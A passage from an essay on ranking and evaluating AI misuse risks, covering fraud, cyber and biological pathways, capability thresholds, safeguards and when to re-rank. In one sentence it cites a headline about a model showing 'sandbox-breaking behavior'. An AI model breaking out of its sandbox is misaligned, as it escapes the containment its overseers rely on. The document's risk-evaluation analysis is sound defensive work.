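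The most serious level, *catastrophic*, began at more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or comparable harm to something like democracy or privacy. If organisations took no new precautions, the experts put the chance of a catastrophe at 21.5% for dangerous AI capabilities and 21% for weapons and cyberattacks. With practical, cost-effective precautions, they put both at 12%. When experts named up to three risks that worried them most, 26.8% chose weapons and cyberattacks, more than any other risk. These results support the priorities in most developers' frameworks.

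Fraud was not among the five most severe risks or the five that worried experts most often. The experts put the chance of a catastrophe, even with precautions, at 5% or more for all 24 risks and above 10% for only five, which did not include fraud. Their estimate for fraud was therefore between 5% and about 10%, compared with 12% for weapons and cyberattacks. The gap is much larger in developers' frameworks, where most companies cover weapons but fraud barely appears.

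The survey can't support a finer comparison, partly because its categories are broad. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* also includes cheating, blackmail and the creation of humiliating sexual imagery in its fraud category. Its weapons category ranges from national weapons programmes to individuals misusing ordinary AI tools. An expert could rate the weapons risk as very severe while believing that evaluators were testing the wrong pathway to it.

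The financial threshold also greatly affects which risks count as catastrophic. Saeri and colleagues originally planned to set it at $10 billion in losses, which some existing crime would already have exceeded. They raised it to $100 billion after finding in a pilot that some risks already did more than $10 billion in damage every year.

The experts may also have been unusually worried. Some volunteered for the survey, and all of them rated only risks they specialised in. In earlier studies, specialists often gave much higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than people with a record of accurate forecasting did. Partly different groups also rated fraud and weapons, so differences between the ratings may reflect who gave them. The experts were not asked which risks would be easiest to reduce, and an evaluator would need to know this before moving staff from one risk to another.

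Some of them did make the critics' argument in their written comments. One was most worried about existing risks, and pointed to phishing and voice-cloning scams as cheap, easy to scale and possible without a breakthrough.

### The case for concentrating on catastrophes

Defenders of current priorities can argue that a rare disaster may cause more expected harm than a great deal of ordinary crime, and a rough calculation supports them. Anterola and colleagues estimated that a publicly available model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview would add about $34 billion a year in losses from phishing and business email fraud, or $171 billion over five years. The experts put the chance of a catastrophe from weapons and cyberattacks at 21%, so the expected loss would be larger than $171 billion if the average catastrophe cost more than about $800 billion. A catastrophe that killed a million people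 would exceed that threshold even at $1 million per life, for a total of $1 trillion.

Both inputs are unreliable. Anterola and colleagues chose their figures to fit an assumed worldwide total, and the 21% covers the whole risk from AI rather than what one model adds. The catastrophic level ranges from $100 billion to more than $10 trillion, so the expected loss could be from $21 billion to over $2 trillion. If most catastrophes caused losses near $100 billion, fraud would be the larger problem. Still, someone mainly concerned about mass death has good reason to spend most of a testing budget on preventing it.

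Evaluators also have reason to test for catastrophic misuse before there is evidence of it. After a common crime such as a new scam, a bank can change its checks before the next attempt. But SaferAI notes that some harms from frontier AI could be irreversible or very large, which would leave little chance to learn by trial and error.

These arguments count only against the claim that evaluators test for the wrong harms. They make the other three claims more pressing. If a biological attack would be far worse than any fraud, it matters even more that evaluators test the pathway, tool and step a real attacker would use.

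Another defence is that police and banks already deal with common crimes such as fraud. Banks have payment records, can freeze accounts and see thousands of cases, whereas an AI developer sees only what its customers type. A developer that spent months studying fraud might learn less than banks already know.

That works as long as the existing defence can handle the number of attempts. Suppose a bank's staff can check 100 suspicious payments a day and usually receive 80. If AI triples the number to 240, 140 go unchecked each day, even if no single fraud is cleverer than before. The bank will find this out after the model is released. Only the developer can measure the model's effect before then, and it could warn the bank.

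The experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues rated developers of general-purpose models, along with governments, regulators and standards bodies, as highly or primarily responsible for addressing nearly all of the 24 risks.

The strongest defence of these evaluations is that evaluators learn little about a model by studying a cheap pathway that needs no AI. A fraudster can bribe an employee today for the same price as before ChatGPT. Bribery belongs on the list as a possible substitute for using AI, but it doesn't involve the model, so evaluators have nothing to test. If they had to examine every cheap crime, they would soon be studying crime in general instead of testing models.

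This holds if AI doesn't affect the pathway, but not if AI changes how many times someone can use it. Suppose five fraudsters call company staff and pretend to be from the bank. Each makes 40 calls a week and 1% of the calls succeed, so the group gets two payments a week. If they switch to AI agents that make 10,000 calls a week, they get 50 payments a week, even though only 0.5% of the calls succeed.

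| | Calls per week | Success rate | Payments per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five people | 200 | 1% | 2 |
| AI agents | 10,000 | 0.5% | 50 |
| AI agents, with accounts for only ten payments | 10,000 | 0.5% | 10 |

With the model, the group steals 25 times as often, even though each AI call is half as likely to succeed as a human call. An evaluator who compared one human call with one AI call would report only the lower success rate, and might even conclude that the model makes the public safer. The fraud was already cheap without AI, but the fraudsters could not repeat it 10,000 times a week.

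The defence is somewhat stronger in the last row, because a shortage of accounts limits the increase to fivefold. Evaluators can find out which row applies by giving people a fixed budget and a fixed period, with and without the model, and counting how many complete frauds they could carry out. The success rate of a single attempt is not enough to determine this.

### A coverage check

An evaluator can use the four claims to look for gaps in an existing programme. For each harm, the evaluator lists the cheapest pathways the threat actor could use, finds the steps that limit them, and marks each of those steps as a *trial*, a *test* or an *assumption*. A trial compares people who have the model with people who don't. A test measures a model's performance, or records a real attack, without such a comparison. Anything else, including an expert's estimate, is an assumption.

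This is how six pathways come out on the evidence from the published studies and incidents above:

| Harm and pathway | Best evidence | Still an assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Theft from companies by false invoices, sent in bulk | Test: models can shift opinions | Whether staff pay, and how many payments the gang can collect |
| Extortion of badly protected companies by AI agents | Test: a real campaign broke into over 100 companies | How often a break-in leads to money, and what it would have cost without AI |
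| Ransom from a well-protected company | Test: models took over a hardened simulated network | Whether human defenders would stop them |
| Political manipulation with AI-written messages | Test: models can shift opinions | Whether the messages reach an audience that trusts them |
| An attack with guns or explosives, planned with a chatbot | Test: auditors obtained plans that experts judged viable | Whether the attacker would have planned any worse without it |
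| A biological attack by a novice | Trial: laboratory work, with models from mid-2025 | The effect of newer models, and every later stage |

Of the pathways listed, only the most elaborate has been tested in a trial. Invoice fraud needs the least skill and equipment, but the evidence on it doesn't cover whether victims pay. The critics are right about invoice fraud, although a developer with unpublished results might fill some of the gaps in the evidence.

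Counting the marks in the table would mislead an evaluator. A team could run three tests for invoice fraud, covering how well a model finds suppliers' names, imitates their style and writes in twelve languages. If the gang's main difficulty is collecting the money, all three tests concern steps that hardly limit the gang. The pathway should get the mark of its bottleneck, though it is still an assumption that collecting the money is the bottleneck here.

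The evaluator should also record which tool each piece of evidence used and when. The laboratory trial would have fully justified its mark in August 2025, but each stronger model released since then has made it a little more like an assumption. Without a date beside the entry, readers of the table would not know this.

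## Using the ranking to choose tests, thresholds and safeguards

The coverage check finds estimates that rest on assumptions, but some assumptions aren't worth testing. Before paying for a test, an evaluator should ask how each possible result would change what the developer does. If none would, the money is better spent elsewhere, even if the pathway being tested ranks first.

### From a ranking to a test plan

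Suppose a developer could add a separate safeguard against each of three pathways, and each safeguard would cost $5 million a year in staff time and lost business. (The figures are invented.)

| Pathway | Harm the safeguard would prevent each year | Best decision without a test | Could a test change it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| False invoices | $20 million to $60 million | Add the safeguard | No |
| Network intrusion | $1 million or $15 million, equally likely | Add the safeguard | Yes |
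| Fake charity appeals | $100,000 to $2 million | Leave it out | No |

The developer should add the safeguard against false invoices without testing and spend the testing money on intrusion, even though false invoices do the most harm. Without a test, the intrusion safeguard would cost $5 million and prevent $8 million of harm on average, for a net gain of $3 million. With a perfect test, the developer would add the safeguard only if it would prevent $15 million of harm. That would gain $10 million half the time, or $5 million on average, so the test is worth at most $2 million. It is worth less if it is unreliable or delays the release.

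This reasoning depends on the ranges being right, and specialists can be badly wrong, as they were about the laboratory trial with 153 novices. Evaluators should therefore reserve some budget for cheap checks on pathways that seem settled.

Cheap tests can also show whether an expensive one is necessary. *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) recommends describing a *limit eval*, the hardest relevant test that anyone could run in practice. One example is having a model guide an amateur through a safe task as difficult as making a chemical or biological weapon. Evaluators can then design cheaper tests that any model able to pass the limit eval would also pass. If a model fails these, evaluators probably don't need to run the limit eval.

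If the model passes the easier test, the developer can pay for the harder one or act as if the model has the capability. Anthropic took the cautious option with Claude Opus 4, turning on stricter protections as its models' test results improved.

Developers can also save money when testing weaker models. Because Claude Haiku 5.5, a small model released in October, was not at the frontier, Anthropic (2026) used only automated tests to assess its chemical and biological capabilities. Haiku got the same safeguards in this area as the stronger Claude Opus 5, so a human trial would probably not have changed much. Still, Haiku beat Opus 5 on one part of one biology test. A model that is weaker overall can be better at a particular step, so evaluators should check each bottleneck separately.

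### Steps that several pathways share

A safeguard does more good when several pathways depend on the step it protects. Suppose a gang has three ways to steal from companies, and each ends with the company paying into an account it has never used before. Banks could hold such payments until somebody at the company confirms them through a known phone number. These invented figures assume that the check stops nine payments in ten:

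| Pathway | Cost per success now | If the developer blocks help with invoices | If banks check new accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| False invoices | $2,000 | $6,000 | $20,000 |
| Calls pretending to be the bank | $3,000 | $3,000 | $30,000 |
| Payments diverted through a hacked email account | $5,000 | $5,000 | $50,000 |

If the developer blocks help with invoices, the gang can start making calls, and the cost of its cheapest success rises only from $2,000 to $3,000. The bank check makes all three pathways ten times as expensive. A check that stopped every such payment would block all three.

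This works only if the gang can't get around the step. If it can persuade victims to pay with gift cards, at least one pathway can avoid the bank. Somebody must also be able to make the step difficult. All three pathways need an internet connection, but nobody is going to stop the gang from getting one.

Steps that several pathways share are also worth testing. Ransomware, espionage and sabotage often require an intruder to move through a network after breaking in, so one good test of that step can improve all three estimates. A mistake in the test would distort all three, which is a reason to test that step more carefully than one that appears in only one pathway.

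### Turning pathways into thresholds

A developer that has ranked the pathways still needs to decide when a model is dangerous enough to require more protection. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) explains how the industry body's member companies do this for cyberattacks, drawing on discussions among them.

Thresholds for frontier AI can be based on compute, capability, outcomes or risk. A compute threshold depends on how much computing power was used to train the model. A capability threshold depends on what the model can do, and an outcome threshold depends on how far the model advances a specific attack scenario. A risk threshold limits the probability or severity of harm. Compute is the easiest to measure, but more of it doesn't always mean more risk. Risk is closest to what people care about, but it is hard to estimate reliably.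 Most companies use capability thresholds as a compromise.

Once a company has found the bottlenecks in a pathway, the Frontier Model Forum suggests testing whether the model is significantly better than other available tools at planning an attack, finding unknown software flaws, writing complex malware, gaining wider access inside a system, and attacking a hardened target without human help. The Forum recommends judging the results together, but says the field has not established which combination would show that a model has crossed a threshold.

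The companies' thresholds mostly concern a model that helps people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks, or one that can carry out a whole attack by itself. The details vary:

| Developer and level | Whom the model helps | What it enables |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | A moderately skilled person | Finding valuable new flaws and automating their exploitation |
| Microsoft, "High" | Someone with low to medium skill | Highly disruptive or destructive attacks |
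| OpenAI, "High" | Nobody in particular | Automated attacks on reasonably hardened targets, or automated discovery and exploitation of useful flaws |
| Google DeepMind, "Uplift level 1" | Nobody in particular | Enough help with high-impact attacks to add harm on a severe scale |

The report acknowledges that words such as "significant" and "meaningful" leave much to each company's judgement. It also notes that the frameworks generally ignore what highly skilled, well-funded groups, which may be able to cause the most harm, could do with a model. It does not settle how to weigh a model that helps thousands of novices a little against one that helps a single group cause a disaster. A ranking by expected harm can compare the two, provided it includes the number of attempts.

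A company could avoid some of this vagueness by stating a threshold as a cost. Karnofsky proposes a similar measure for persuasion, the number of people a campaign influences per dollar spent.

Such a threshold has to leave time to build the safeguard. Suppose a theft worth $1 million currently costs $8 million per success, the cost halves every six months, and the safeguard takes six months to build. The theft becomes profitable when its cost falls below $1 million, so the developer has to start building by the time the cost reaches $2 million.

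### CB-1 and CB-2

Anthropic grades its thresholds for chemical and biological weapons by how difficult the pathway is. According to its *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (September 2026), a model has *CB-1* capabilities if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It has *CB-2* capabilities if it could replace the rare experts a team would need to develop a novel one.

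An easier pathway can matter more than a harder one. Far more people have a basic technical background than could lead a team developing a new weapon, so the pathways covered by CB-1 could contribute more to the total risk. A developer shouldn't stop addressing them just because its models have passed that level and its evaluators are now watching for CB-2.

Anthropic judged, "with some uncertainty", that Mythos 5.1 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2. In November 2026, it decided that a new model, Mythos 5.2, had not reached CB-2 either. The blogger thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed with the decision but asked what result would have changed it.

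In the published results, graders estimated that teams using Mythos 5.2 would have needed 15 working days to reproduce their reports without it, up from 8.4 days for reports produced with Claude Opus 5.5. However, no team's report has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The low scores support Anthropic's decision, since saving a team time is different from replacing an expert it doesn't have. But models could keep reducing the time this work takes without crossing CB-2, and checking only that threshold would miss the change.

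MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination* for Mythos 5.1 finds that most of Anthropic's case depends on exercises in which people used the models and did not get good enough strategic judgement or expert-level ideas from them. These exercises are more relevant to CB-2 than a quiz score, but they are hard to repeat for every release.

The wording of CB-2 has also changed. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the threshold used to cover AI that could "significantly help" threat actors, and now covers AI that could "functionally substitute" for scarce expertise. Anthropic says its models may give relevant threat actors significant uplift but do not meet the new threshold. Read literally, the old wording might already have covered those models. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* notes that Anthropic calls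 the change a clarification, but a reader comparing decisions from before and after it still needs to know which wording applied to each.

Anthropic adds protection before a model reaches CB-2. It treats Opus 5.5 as a CB-1 model but gives it broader safeguards than Opus 5, including limits on biology research that could be used for harm as well as good. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* proposes formal levels between the thresholds, based on how far a model weakens particular bottlenecks. These levels would fit well with a ranking, because each could specify the step that has become easier and the safeguard that should follow.

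### When the safeguard belongs outside the model

In the payment example, even perfect filters can't raise the cost of false invoices above $6,000 per success, which is what they cost the gang without the model. The bank check raises it to $20,000 while the gang still has the model. When the cheapest pathway hardly depends on the model, the most useful safeguard is usually somewhere else:

| What limits the attacker | Who can act | Possible safeguard |
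|---|---|---|
| Collecting stolen money | Bank | Confirm first payments to new accounts |
| Getting restricted materials | Supplier | Check who the customer is and why they want them |
| Finding a system with an unfixed flaw | Software vendor | Release fixes quickly and install them automatically |
| Getting expert help that no other tool provides | AI developer | Filter requests and vet customers |

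Karnofsky uses this reasoning to keep some harms out of his list of thresholds. He expects that if AI made fraud easier, banks might improve their detection before the losses became too large. That depends on how quickly banks react, which a developer can't control. If a bank needs six months to introduce a check, the developer may have to restrict the model until it is in place.

Developers can also help the people who run these outside defences. The Frontier Model Forum lists sharing information about misuse and giving vetted defenders access to stronger models as ways to do this, although people can fake credentials and insiders can abuse their access. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) quotes an engineer at Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, as saying that Mythos 5.2 roughly doubled its predecessor's results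 in finding flaws. Once Mozilla fixes a flaw and people install the update, attackers can no longer exploit it, whichever model they use.

For safeguards inside the model, evaluators should check what a blocked user gets instead. When Fable 5.2, the public version of Mythos 5.2, blocks a cybersecurity request, Anthropic provides an answer from the older Opus 4.8. Evaluators should therefore compare a pathway using Fable with the same pathway using whatever help Opus 4.8 will give, rather than with no AI.

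### When to rank again

A ranking needs an expiry date, but some events, most obviously a model release, should trigger a review sooner. *Section 2*, an online summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, says that when a new model is "significantly more capable", Anthropic must discuss how the model affects the previous risk report. Anthropic publishes those reports every three to six months, but it released three versions of Mythos between June and November 2026. An evaluator can save time by redoing only the steps where the new model performs differently.

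Falling prices can also change the ranking. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) listed prices of $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens in June. By November, the new versions cost 20% less, at $8 and $40, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The cost per task can fall faster, because a better model may need fewer tokens. Anthropic reported that the 5.1 models matched or beat Fable 5 on some coding benchmarks at roughly half the cost per task.

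The evaluator can work out in advance how far AI costs must fall to change the ranking. Suppose telephone fraud costs $3,000 per success, including $1,000 for AI, while invoice fraud costs $2,600 and uses almost no AI. Telephone fraud becomes cheaper than invoice fraud once its AI cost falls by more than 40%, to below $600.

An open-weight release changes the baseline, so the developer should recalculate what each safeguard achieves and may need to shift its effort to working with banks, suppliers and software vendors. The developer can prepare before the release, since open-weight models have recently trailed closed ones by only a few months on cyber tasks.

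The last trigger is an incident that contradicts an estimate. Clubic's *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité* reports that Anthropic discovered its biological-weapons filters had been off for eleven months on platforms used by outside contractors. The lapse involved about 50,000 people and 133 million exchanges. A later review found no clearly concerning malicious use, but Anthropic still raised its estimate of chemical and biological risk from "very low" to "low but not negligible", partly because there might be similar problems it had not found.

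That was the right response, because the incident provided more evidence about the safeguards than about the attackers. A single internal setting had stopped the system from both blocking dangerous exchanges and logging alerts about them. An analyst who had assumed these failures were independent would have badly underestimated the chance of both happening at once. After such an incident, an evaluator should correct the estimate for every pathway that relies on the same safeguard.

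### What to publish

Outsiders can't judge a ranking without knowing which threat actors it covers, what those actors could already do, how the analysts made their estimates and how uncertain the estimates are. They also need the date, the model version, and the result that would have crossed each threshold. A developer can publish all of this without describing how to carry out an attack.

Publishing a list of the cheapest pathways to mass harm, with the bottleneck in each and ways around it, would save an attacker much of the planning. The argument for secrecy is weaker for common fraud, since criminals already know the methods and banks need to know which ones AI is making cheaper. The developer should therefore decide separately for each pathway how much to publish. For a dangerous one, it could describe only the actor, the broad stages, a range for the cost and the direction of change.

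Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is public in redacted form and includes a section on the scope of the redactions. Readers still have to trust that the redacted parts don't weaken the conclusion. An independent reviewer with access to the full version could confirm this publicly without revealing their contents.

Mint's *AI for bioweapons?* covers a report in which Anthropic described misuse in seven areas, including fraud and biology, between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic says the cases are the most notable and novel ones it found and aren't typical. Analysts can use them to identify pathways they had missed, but not to estimate how common those pathways are. For a ranking, it would be more useful to publish the number of attempts detected in each area and any changes in how the company looks for them, which would give attackers little help.

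### Questions for a reviewer

1. Which threat actor, harm and baseline does each entry assume, and when did the analysts last check them?
2. Which cheap alternatives use no AI, or use a model the developer doesn't control?
3. Which estimate, if changed within its plausible range, would put a different pathway first?
4. For each planned test, what result would change a decision, and which decision?
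5. Did the developer write down what would count as crossing the threshold before it saw the results?
6. Could one fault disable several of the safeguards that protect a pathway?
7. Would a bank, supplier or software vendor be better placed to stop the attack, and has anyone asked them?
8. Who is responsible for noticing a price fall, an open-weight release or an incident that makes the ranking out of date?
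9. Has someone independent read the unredacted version and confirmed that the missing parts don't change the conclusion?
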